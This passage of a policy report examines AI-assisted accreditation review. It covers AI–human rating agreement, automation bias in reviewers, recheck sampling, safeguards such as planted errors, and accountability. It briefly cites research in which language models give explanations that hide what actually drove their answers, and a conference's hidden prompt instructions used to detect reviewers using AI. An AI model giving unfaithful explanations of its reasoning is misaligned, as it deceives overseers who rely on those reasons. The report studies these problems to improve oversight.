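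One human expert rated all three versions, using a checklist to record whether each of three elements was present and at least moderately good, and a rubric to score seven criteria from 1 to 4. ChatGPT-5 and Microsoft Copilot Pro then each did the same five times, producing 300 scores between them.

The AI scores matched the expert's in 59% of cases. Recalculating from the published tables gives 76% agreement for the strong version of the report, 56% for the moderate one and 45% for the weak one. The drop from moderate to weak comes entirely from the checklist, since agreement on the rubric alone was 66% for the strong version and 37% for each of the others.

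Agreement on the checklist was much higher, at 87% for ChatGPT and 89% for Copilot, but these figures have the same weakness as the 28 out of 30. The expert answered "yes" to eight of the nine checklist questions, so a rater who always said "yes" would have scored 89%. Copilot answered "yes" to every question in all five of its runs. ChatGPT caught the one failing element, the improvement plan in the weak report, in one of its five runs.

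Both AI systems tended to score towards the middle of the rubric's scale, so they underrated the strong report and overrated the weak one. The expert's average fell by 0.86 points from each version to the next, while the AI averages fell by about 0.4. If an agency used such scores to decide which programmes need a closer look, the weakest ones would stand out less than they should.

Green and colleagues also read the reasons the systems gave. Both systems counted an exit interview as a direct measure of learning because the report called it one, although a direct measure examines students' work and an exit interview only records what students say. Both often counted any mention of a change as proof that the programme had acted on its results. Once, ChatGPT criticised two learning outcomes that appeared in none of the reports. Copilot gave the weak report full marks for interpreting its results,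 but based that score on a different section.

The labelling problem may be the most worrying for accreditation, because colleges label their own evidence. A college could title a document "How we inform students about grade appeals" even if it had never sent the document to a student. Green and colleagues point out that untrained people make the same mistake, so the problem is a reason to train reviewers as well as to distrust software.

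Average scores can hide disagreements on individual criteria. For the moderate report, ChatGPT's average rubric score was 3.03 and the expert's was 3.00, but ChatGPT matched the expert on individual criteria in only 10 of 35 cases. The averages were close because ChatGPT's harsh scores and its generous ones cancelled each other out. An agency that tests AI by comparing overall results could easily miss errors in the findings a college has to act on.

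These results rest on one fictional report and one expert's ratings, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed with the first. Two experts had developed the checklist prompt by reflecting on how they judged the strong version, which may have made the prompt fit that version best. The team used the free versions of the systems from autumn 2025 with default settings and deliberately did not correct misunderstandings in conversation, so a careful user would probably get better ratings.

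### Predicting panels from indicators

AQU Catalunya's risk model predicts panels' decisions from numerical indicators rather than documents. Torrents Vilà and Mancho Fora (2024), in *Anàlisi preliminar de l'ús de la intel·ligència artificial en l'acreditació de titulacions*, describe the first version, based on 1,235 evaluations of bachelor's and master's programmes between 2015 and 2021. They started with more than 70 indicators and kept the 13 that correlated best with past results, such as the share of credits taught by staff with a doctorate. They trained a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees on different samples of the data and uses their most common prediction.

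The model flagged 99% of the bachelor's programmes and all the master's programmes that panels had refused or accredited with conditions. It also wrongly flagged 10% of the sound bachelor's programmes and 5% of the sound master's programmes. If one in ten bachelor's programmes deserved conditions, about half of those flagged would be false alarms. That is acceptable if the agency uses the flags only to decide which programmes to examine first.

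The detection rates are probably too high. Conditional results were rare, so Torrents Vilà and Mancho Fora duplicated them at random to balance the data, and the 99% seems to include the copies. They list four bachelor's programmes that the model wrongly passed and put this error at 1%. Even allowing for rounding, four is 1% only of a group of at least 267. That is more than half of the 496 bachelor's evaluations in the model, which is too many if conditional results were rare. They set aside 30% of the data for testing but don't say whether they made the copies before or after that. If they made them before, they tested the model partly on programmes they had also used to train it.

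The first version did better for master's programmes than for bachelor's, supposedly because there were more of them to learn from. The later version, described in ENQA's article, did much worse for master's programmes. Neither account explains the reversal. The two accounts probably concern the same project, since AQU Catalunya described the work it presented at ENQA's workshop as an analysis developed in 2024. Test results inflated by duplicates could explain why the apparent success with master's programmes didn't last, but so could changes in the data or the model. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on the 99% and 100% figures, which AQU Catalunya's *Artificial intelligence in quality assessment* repeats without mentioning the duplicates.

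A fairer test would use programmes that panels evaluated after the model was finished. Torrents Vilà and Mancho Fora proposed this, starting with the 2022 results.

### Whether a human panel is the right yardstick

All these comparisons count a match with human reviewers as a success. This makes sense if the reviewers are usually right, but panels also disagree with each other, and the Ontario trial had no second panel. Another three reviewers auditing the same college might have rated 3.4 and 5.8 "met" and found a problem elsewhere. The AI's two misses would then look more like ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

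The Catalan data give a specific reason to doubt the panels' ratings. In 3% to 5% of evaluations, panels gave a programme the highest rating, progress towards excellence, although its graduates reported low satisfaction. Programmes whose graduates were happier with the information on the website tended to get slightly lower ratings for public information. Graduates can be dissatisfied with a good programme, so this doesn't prove the panels wrong. But at a workshop on the results, the agency's quality staff said that they hardly used the satisfaction survey. They also classed as critical 30 indicators that had little connection with the panels' ratings. A model trained to predict those ratings would learn to give little weight to graduate satisfaction and these indicators, and its predictions would score well as a result.

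*A Course Intelligence Platform for Higher Education* (Yuan, Hu and Zhao, 2026) compares AI and expert scores for 100 courses at a Chinese university. Kimi, a general-purpose model, gave 73% of the courses a score of 85 or more, the threshold for an excellent course. A version of the Llama model that the researchers had trained further on past expert scores gave only 27% of the courses such a score. The trained model's scores correlated much better with the experts' (0.75, against 0.52 for Kimi). But they fell within a narrower range than the original Llama's, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the experts' habit of avoiding extreme scores as well as their standards. For this reason among others, they propose treating human ratings as a reference rather than an error-free standard. They developed the platform they tested, so they benefit if its disagreements with experts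 are not all counted as errors, but the argument is sound.

High agreement can come from guessing. Thelwall (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, asked older models to score 58 journal articles that a university department had already rated. The AI scores correlated moderately with the department's whether the models saw the full text or only the title and abstract. A model that scores an article just as well without the full text can't really be evaluating the research. An agency could run the same check on an audit by giving the AI only the college's self-evaluation report. If the AI's ratings agreed with the panel's as often as they did when it had all the documents, the other documents would have contributed little to the agreement.

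One partial solution is to use the level of agreement between people as the benchmark. For each of 504 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared one human reviewer's score and the AI's score with the average of the remaining human reviewers' scores. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and the individual human reviewers 0.835. GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) did worse than the humans.

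At least one recent model's ratings are closer to the reviewers' average than a typical reviewer's are. This seriously challenges the view that AI ratings can't match human ones, but the measure favours cautious raters. A model that stays near the middle of the scale will seldom be far from an average, just as an assistant that always answers "met" will seldom disagree with a lenient panel. The result was more modest on a test that rewards telling papers apart. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Style over Substance?* also warns that agreement with people doesn't rule out a bias towards certain writing styles.

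For some requirements, an agency can check AI ratings without comparing them with human ratings. It can check whether every course outline links to the appeals policy and survey students to find out whether they know about the policy. Judgement is needed only to decide whether a gap in one programme out of many means that the college has "partially met" the requirement. A trial that separated these steps would show whether the AI had missed the evidence or had found it and weighed it differently. At the Ontario college, for example, OCQAS could have asked the coordinators under 3.4 and 5.8 what information they had received.

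### Results with newer models

The models in the Ontario trial and in Green's study are no longer current, and Thelwall's are older still. An agency should test for the mistakes those models made, but today's systems won't necessarily repeat them. A newer model might well classify an exit interview correctly as an indirect measure, or avoid filling a gap in the minutes with an assumption.

Some trials of more recent models come from medical research, where reviewers also judge documents against checklists. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a checklist for reporting observational studies in rheumatology. Both models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting items, but less well on complex ones. Agreement among all raters, human and AI, was 85%, with an AC1 of 0.83. The abstract on clinical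 trials reports a kappa of 0.83 between AI and people, far above Ontario's 0.47, although kappas are hard to compare between tasks with different mixes of ratings.

Agreement with human reviewers can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as the model. *Agreement between artificial intelligence and human assessment in quality appraisal* (2026), another abstract for the ISPOR conference, reports that a refined prompt raised the kappa from 0.37 to 0.54 on a 36-item checklist for economic studies. The largest disagreements were on questions that call for judgement. The Ontario assistant received only a short general prompt, so the same model might have done better with a refined one.

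Across these studies, AI does best on items that a reader can settle by finding a passage, and worse on items that require weighing evidence. The newer models tested show the same pattern, though the gap may be narrowing. The pattern also partly reflects how the studies measure success, since human reviewers tend to disagree more with each other on items that require judgement.

Agencies could learn much more from the records they already have. At the Ontario college's rate of three shortfalls, audits of OCQAS's 24 colleges would find about 72 in a five-year cycle. That would be enough to estimate, to within about 12 percentage points, the share of shortfalls an AI system finds. The agency could do this without waiting five years by running a current model on the evidence from audits it has already finished, provided the colleges agreed and the model had no access to the published reports.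 The agency should include the colleges that did badly and give some of the files to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's ratings.

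## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Agencies that let AI propose ratings usually rely on a person to correct the bad ones. In the Ontario trial, a reviewer would have had to look at a rating of "met" and suspect that it was wrong. Agencies with permissive policies assume that whoever signs a report has done this kind of checking.

The Ontario trial could not test whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, because the panel rated the college without seeing the AI's answers. The experiments discussed below studied pathology experts, military cadets, paid online workers and reviewers of conference papers. None involved an accreditation panel, so any conclusions about panels are inferences from similar work.

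### How a check can fail

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software, summarises the research on automation bias in people and separates errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem that the aid did not flag. Suppose the AI proposes "met" for requirement 5.6 at the invented college and cites the appeals policy on the website. A reviewer with 29 other requirements to check finds this plausible and moves on, which is an error of commission. If the system gives her only a list of problems and nursing isn't on it, she may never open the nursing interview, which is an error of omission. An agency makes errors of omission part of its procedure if it tells reviewers to look only at the flags.

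When reviewers miss the AI's mistakes, the cause is mostly inattention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that people monitor a machine poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This is understandable, because if 28 ratings in 30 are right, most checks turn up nothing, and the time seems better spent on work that no machine is doing. Parasuraman and Manzey also found this bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. On a panel of three, each reviewer may also assume that one of the others has read the file.

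Anchoring is the influence of a first number or first version on later judgements. A colleague's draft can have the same effect as an AI's, so anchoring doesn't require trust in machines. If the AI's draft describes "a minor inconsistency in the nursing outlines", the panel will probably discuss whether "minor" is the right word. If the panel had started from the interview, it would have discussed two students who did not know they could appeal. A draft also settles which topics the report covers, and reviewers find it much harder to notice a missing paragraph than to improve an existing one.

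Loss of skill takes longer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who only supervise automation get out of practice at the work, and then have to take over in the cases the automation can't handle. A reviewer learns what convincing evidence for 5.6 looks like by rating it from scratch at several colleges. If she spends those audits confirming the AI's proposed ratings, she will be less able to spot a bad one, and a newcomer may never learn how. Panels are vulnerable because they already get little practice. OCQAS runs only about five audits a year and shares them among its reviewers.

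There is less evidence for this third problem, that experienced reviewers lose skill when they use AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who got fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. That work studied learning and did not test whether experienced people lose a skill. A direct test would follow the same reviewers through several audits with and without AI.

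### What people catch when they look

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to accept or reject the figure. The researchers had written the statements without using an AI and planted errors of the kinds that language models make.

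Participants caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the rules for what counts as an emission to recognise. A panel faces a similar range of errors. A wrong date on a policy is easy to see, but a reviewer has to think about what would satisfy requirement 5.6 to notice the mistake in "the policy exists, so the college communicates it". Experienced reviewers know their standards far better than online workers know emissions rules after a short tutorial, so they would probably catch more than 31% of such errors, but the order of difficulty is more likely to be the same.

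In one study, half the participants had to type in the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, apparently to save effort. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall (68%, against 66% for the others). In a threshold review, these two kinds of error have different consequences, so they don't cancel out. An agency that asks for written reasons for "partially met" but not for "met" gives its reviewers the same incentive to agree. It could remove that incentive by asking for a sentence of evidence for either rating.

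Other findings from the experiment are harder to apply. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, but this is a correlation, and fewer than half the participants had answered the questions about their attitudes. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, though it was only £0.75. It also made no difference whether the first three statements were all right or all wrong. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites the same experiment, notes research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. It therefore isn't clear how much a good first impression makes people careless.

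Experts are better than online workers at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still accept some. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the risk when it was wrong must have been higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

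*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered first and then saw advice. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The study measures only errors of commission, so it doesn't cover errors of omission, such as a reviewer never opening the nursing interview.

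Some of the older findings may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. An accreditation panel should therefore catch most of the obvious errors in the files it reads. Errors that call for judgement, and errors in files nobody opens, are more worrying.

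### Conference reviewers

The closest large experiment to a review panel comes from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with 24,661 submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a complete ban on language models with a rule that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers moved to the ban a random 10% of the papers whose authors had accepted the looser rule.

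The rule made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of the 1,686 papers under the ban and 26.5% of the 15,191 under the looser rule, with mean scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer. Among 940 papers that each had reviewers randomly assigned to both rules, the scores differed by 0.002.

Permission to use AI did not push scores up or down, which is reassuring about limited assistance. The result is less informative about whether reviewers catch AI mistakes, because nobody recorded which AI outputs were wrong, and errors that raise some scores and lower others would cancel out in an average. The two groups also differed less in practice than their rules suggest. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser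 rule reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. These figures give a first idea of how often reviewers ignore such rules, at least in a field where people know the tools well. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers to catch offenders, but these flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban.

In the survey, 83.7% of the reviewers who used a language model said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their finished reviews. About one in six did not, although the conference had told every reviewer that they were fully responsible for the content. Some may have had doubts that had nothing to do with AI. But people can evidently submit a judgement under their own responsibility without fully believing it, and self-reports probably understate how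 often they do.

An earlier finding on scores suggests the opposite. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviews scored a paper about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. The reviewers who used AI had chosen to do so, and they may already have been more lenient or more hurried. Random assignment at ICML removes this problem, so its result is better evidence of what a permissive rule does. It doesn't show what happens when AI drafts the whole review, because neither of ICML's rules allowed that.

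A randomised trial at ICLR 2025 tested an AI tool that commented on finished reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that over 20,000 reviews received comments, and that the system withheld comments on 829 others because those comments failed automatic reliability tests. According to Kim and colleagues, 27% of reviewers who got comments revised their reviews, and blinded judges found the revised reviews more informative. Most reviewers changed nothing, so they were hardly accepting suggestions automatically, though some may not have read them.

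### Whether people and AI do better together

Agencies that keep a person in charge expect the person and the software together to do better than the software alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using results from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a panel does when it picks a rating.

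How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. On identifying birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

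A panel that rates better than the AI should therefore gain from its help. But if a future system rates better than panels do, their corrections may make its ratings worse on average, so agencies can't assume that a human final decision is the more accurate one. However, these experiments used tasks with a known right answer, and for many accreditation standards it would be hard even to establish that the AI was the better rater.

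Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and thought the conclusion was too pessimistic. A typical experiment lasted one session and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got AI explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95% interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

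This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but accreditation resembles the conditions without feedback. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a rating of "met" will rarely hear about it, because the next audit may be five years away, with a different panel, and the college will have changed by then. Unless an agency deliberately creates feedback, the more pessimistic results are the better guide to what its reviewers will do.

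Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, made a broader objection before most of these experiments were run. His article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people cannot reliably do the checking they require. It argues that the policies create a false sense of security, because governments trust a safeguard that doesn't work and adopt doubtful software as a result. The later experiments support a narrower claim, since people catch some kinds of error quite well. Green also proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. That still makes sense, but few policies on AI in accreditation cite such evidence.

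### Rechecking thirty ratings

Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the ratings she checks. If the panel's findings in Ontario were right, two of the AI's 29 "met" ratings were wrong, and a reviewer who rechecked only the shortfall the AI flagged would have missed both.

Suppose a panel also rechecks six of the 29 "met" ratings, chosen at random. The chance that all six miss both errors is

(23 ÷ 29) × (22 ÷ 28) = 0.62

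because the first error has to be among the 23 ratings left out, and the second among the 22 other places left out. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore about 38%. The table gives other sample sizes. Its last column assumes that every requirement takes an equal share of the 62 hours each Ontario reviewer spent on documents.

| "Met" ratings rechecked | Finds at least one error | Finds both | Hours per reviewer |
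|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 38% | 4% | 12 |
| 12 | 67% | 16% | 25 |
| 16 | 81% | 30% | 33 |
| 29 | 100% | 100% | 60 |

A panel that wants an 80% chance of finding even one of the errors has to redo more than half the work. These figures are also too optimistic, because they assume that reviewers catch every error they recheck. If reviewers caught only 31% of the errors they examined, as online workers did with conceptual errors in Beck's experiment, six rechecks would find at least one error about 12% of the time, and rechecking all 29 would do so only 52% of the time. An experienced panel should do better, but it would still see the AI's answer while reading each file.

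A panel avoids this dependence only by rating all 30 requirements without seeing the AI's ratings. It then loses much of the time the AI would save, because the AI can only help find documents and draft text, or give a second opinion at the end.

Reviewers can catch many more errors by rechecking the kinds of requirements the AI is most likely to get wrong. Both of the AI's misses in Ontario concerned whether information had reached the people who needed it. If ten of the 30 requirements were of this type and an agency rechecked six of those ten at random, it would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the two errors. But the agency would have to guess correctly where the AI is weak, and it would miss any errors elsewhere.

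Random rechecks are more useful to the agency than to a single college. If OCQAS rechecked six "met" ratings in each of 24 audits, and each audit contained two wrong "met" ratings, it would find about ten of the 48 errors. Most of the affected colleges would keep a wrong rating. But the agency would learn roughly how often "met" is wrong, and could stop using the tool for requirements where the errors cluster.

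### Comparing the safeguards

The table below compares six safeguards an agency could adopt. The costs are rough judgements, since none of the experiments measured them for a panel.

| Safeguard | Cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's rating | High | Experiments show less over-reliance | Some people still switch to wrong advice |
| Links to source passages | Low | Indirect, from research on explanations | No link to evidence the AI missed |
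| Random rechecks | Rises with the sample | Arithmetic | Small samples miss most errors |
| Planted errors | Moderate | Indirect, from research on feedback | Someone must remove every one |
| Records of overrides | Low | None on accuracy | A low count is ambiguous |
| Time set aside for checking | Moderate to high | Mixed | Reviewers may spend it on other work |

Having reviewers judge before seeing the AI's rating has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and it counters anchoring because reviewers have no proposal to start from. However, some of the pathologists and cadets gave up a correct answer even though they had judged first, so the agency should keep the original rating on file and ask for a reason if it changes. The panel also has to read the evidence properly beforehand, because judging first doesn't help if a reviewer enters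 "met" for everything just to unlock the AI's ratings.

A link to the passage behind each rating saves the reviewer a search through 400 documents. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A good link should make checking easier. It would have exposed the Ontario assistant's assumption about advisory committees by leading the reviewer to minutes with few specifics. For requirement 5.6, however, the link would lead to a real appeals policy on a real website, which might make the reviewer more confident in a wrong rating.

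Planted errors are the least familiar safeguard in this setting. An agency would deliberately change a few AI ratings, see whether the panel noticed, and then reveal the changes. This measures checking directly, as Beck and colleagues did, and gives reviewers feedback that accreditation otherwise lacks. Panels might miss many of the errors, since reviewers can miss a great deal even without AI. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted in a paper. A planted error that remained in the final report would harm a real college, so someone outside the panel would need to keep a list of the changes and reverse them all before the decision. Using old audits would avoid that risk but give reviewers extra work.

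An agency can easily log how often reviewers change the AI's ratings, but the count alone doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes. If a panel changes none of 30 ratings, the tool may be accurate or the panel may not have checked. Frequent changes don't prove good checking either, since the pathologists' changes did more harm than good. The log becomes informative when the agency compares it with planted errors, rechecks or appeals.

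The evidence that more time alone improves reviewers' checking is weak. In Beck's experiment, the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, although people who took longer missed fewer errors after the analysis adjusted for other differences. Reviewers may still need more time. In Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), Ben Green observes that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, and ICML reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload. An agency that gives reviewers extra hours would do better to tie them to a specific task, such as reading the interview transcripts for every requirement on communication.

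An agency with limited money could have reviewers rate the ten or so requirements that depend most on interviews before seeing the AI's ratings, and recheck four of the others at random. At the Ontario rate, this would take each reviewer about 29 hours instead of 62. If both missed shortfalls were among the ten, the panel would rate those requirements without any influence from the AI. If both were among the other requirements, the four rechecks would probably miss them, and the college would get two ratings that no person had examined.

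## Why someone must answer for the decision

When an agency refuses to accredit a programme because of a rating that nobody examined, the college will want to know who made the decision and why. Agencies usually reply that a person remains responsible, and treat this as obvious. There is a good argument for this, but agencies tend to conclude more from it than it supports.

### The argument from accountability

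In the influential paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct and bear the consequences, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. In accreditation, the actor is usually the agency, and the forum may be an appeal committee, a court or a ministry.

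Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. An accreditation decision can seriously affect an institution and its students.
2. The agency therefore owes them reasons and a chance to contest the decision.
3. Whoever answers for the decision must be able to explain it, revise it and bear consequences if it was wrong.
4. An AI system cannot bear consequences.
5. So people must answer for the decision.

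The argument's conclusion is that someone must answer for the decision, which leaves open whether a person or an AI does the work. An agency that uses the argument to keep AI from proposing ratings must also assume that nobody can properly answer for a judgement no person formed. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### Who gets to ask

Most people would agree that refusals do serious harm and that a refused college deserves reasons. But appeals expose only errors that hurt the college. No college appeals against a rating of "met", and both of the AI's errors in the Ontario trial were mistaken ratings of "met".

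Students have the weakest means of challenging a decision that wrongly passes a programme. Under BFUG's *ESG 2027 Draft for Discussion* (2026), the March draft of the revised European standards, agencies "may" have a policy for complaints from third parties. A student in a weak programme may not discover the problem until an employer does. An agency with an excellent appeals procedure could therefore still be unaccountable to the students it was supposed to protect, so someone, such as a ministry or the body that reviews the agency, has to check for lenient errors.

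### Reasons from software and reasons from people

AI could make agencies more accountable by attaching a document and a page number to every finding. Such findings are much easier to contest than a statement that the panel "was not convinced", which is all a tired panel may write.

A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. Newer models may behave differently. People do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and none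 gave its position as a reason.

Human reasons commit the person who gives them, even if they aren't reliably more honest than a model's. If a panel chair tells a college that two half-time contracts do not make a full-time teacher, the college can ask whether the panel applied that rule to other programmes, and the chair has to defend or withdraw it. A model can answer the same question, perhaps very well, but its answer commits nobody unless the agency adopts it. An agency can accept AI-drafted reasons as its own if it is willing to be held to them in the next case too.

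### Whether an organisation can answer by itself

Bovens discusses what political scientists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that an outsider cannot tell whom to blame. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation accountable, so the outsider doesn't have to find the individual. Other remedies are to hold its head accountable, to hold all its members accountable collectively, or to hold each member accountable for their own contribution.

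A strong objection to requiring that a person form the judgement is that the agency itself could answer for it. An agency could say, "Our system produced this rating, we adopted it, and we will correct it and pay for the harm if it was wrong." It would be explaining the rating, revising it if necessary and bearing the consequences, even though no reviewer had weighed the evidence.

Whether an explanation written after the decision is good enough seems to depend on the requirement. If a standard calls for three full-time teachers, anyone can count the contracts later, and the explanation is as good as one written on the day of the decision. If it calls for a coherent curriculum, the agency has to find people to judge the curriculum after the appeal arrives. They would be forming a new judgement while working for an organisation that wants the old result to stand.

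In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency can defend an order only on the grounds it relied on when it issued the order. The rule does not bind private accreditors, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a college can't respond before a decision to reasons given only afterwards. An organisation can therefore answer for a finding without relying on any individual if an outsider could reproduce that finding from the file. For other findings, it needs someone who weighed the evidence at the time.

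### What consequences add

An agency can switch off or retrain a bad system, but neither penalizes the software. The company that sold the system could pay damages, which may help the agency recover its losses. But the college under review has no contract with the company and no way to question it.

Human reviewers also face few consequences. In most cases the worst that can happen is that the agency doesn't invite them again. If accountability required a real penalty for each individual, ordinary peer review wouldn't qualify either. Bovens's definition requires only that the actor be open to consequences, and having to defend a poor finding in front of colleagues is one. Expecting to do so may also make reviewers more careful. A reviewer who will have to explain her rating at a hearing has a reputation to protect, which software does not, and this gives her a reason to read the interview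 notes first.

### Gaps and crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict what it will do and have some control over it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

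Matthias's worry about unpredictability does not fit accreditation software well. The software may be just as unpredictable, but it produces a text, and weeks usually pass before that text has any effect. A reviewer who could not have predicted a proposed rating can still check the evidence and reject it. If the timetable leaves no room for that, the people who set it can be held responsible. The worry applies better to errors that no single review would reveal, such as a slight preference across hundreds of files for colleges that write polished English. Only the agency has the records to detect such a pattern, so it makes sense to hold the agency responsible for looking.

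Making a named person answerable can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. When an automated system fails, she argued, the nearest person often takes the blame for events they could barely control, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew misread the situation.

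Suppose a panel chair signs for 30 proposed ratings after an afternoon with the file. The college knows who signed, but she cannot explain the ratings, and the agency can blame her carelessness for problems caused by its own bad procedure. The experiments on checking suggest that she would miss some errors even if she tried hard.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a reply in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which they wrote mainly with weapons and vehicles in mind. They set two conditions:

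- **Tracking:** the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who use it, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** its results lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

A tool that rates requirement 5.6 "met" whenever an appeals policy exists fails the tracking condition, because the agency cares whether students know about the policy. The tracing condition fails if the chair does not know that the tool skips scanned pages, even if she signs every sheet. These two conditions explain what is wrong with an empty signature better than a rule that a human must be "in the loop" does.

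But the theory protects human judgement less than its name suggests. Under the theory, a system that tracked the right reasons very well could run without a person approving each result, as long as somebody understood it and took responsibility for it. It is also unclear how an agency would measure tracking, except by testing the system's ratings against evidence that people had examined carefully. Advocates of human final decisions need an argument beyond accountability if they want a person to judge every requirement.

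### Acceptance by peers

Legitimacy could be one reason someone must answer for the decision. On this view, institutions accept unwelcome judgements partly because people who do the same work made them. Eve Alcock of the UK's Quality Assurance Agency, writing for the European University Association, says human engagement based on academic expertise and peer review is a core tenet of quality assurance. She warns that if technology-enhanced reviews grow "too fast and too far", they could undermine confidence in their judgements. That loss of confidence would be a problem even if the agency could explain every rating and compensate every college it wronged.

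Alcock predicts how institutions will react but gives no data. Peers have also not always been the only source of authority. Ghitulica and Dakovic (2026), in *Quality Assurance in the European Higher Education Area*, write that students in medieval Bologna fined a professor who drew fewer than five listeners to a regular lecture, while guilds of teachers controlled entry to the profession. The student member of a modern panel combines the two traditions fairly well.

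Peer reviewers can lose trust too, as NAAC's visiting teams did in India. A small college judged by professors from large universities may not regard them as its peers. If colleges came to find software fairer than such panels, that would weaken the argument from legitimacy but not the one from accountability. For now, legitimacy probably favours human judgement, especially in improvement reviews, where a college will act on advice only if it believes it.

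Agencies also have a reason to disclose AI use even when its output is accurate. If an agency tells a college that peer reviewers found its curriculum incoherent, when they only approved a paragraph written by a chatbot, the college accepts the finding on false grounds.

### One appeal

Failing a single criterion can make a whole programme non-compliant. Under Greece's new rules for programmes at branches of foreign universities, outside experts assess each programme against 11 criteria, according to the Greek news site Dnews. A programme complies if it fails none of them and only partially meets no more than three. Among other requirements, it must have at least three full-time teachers in its first year.

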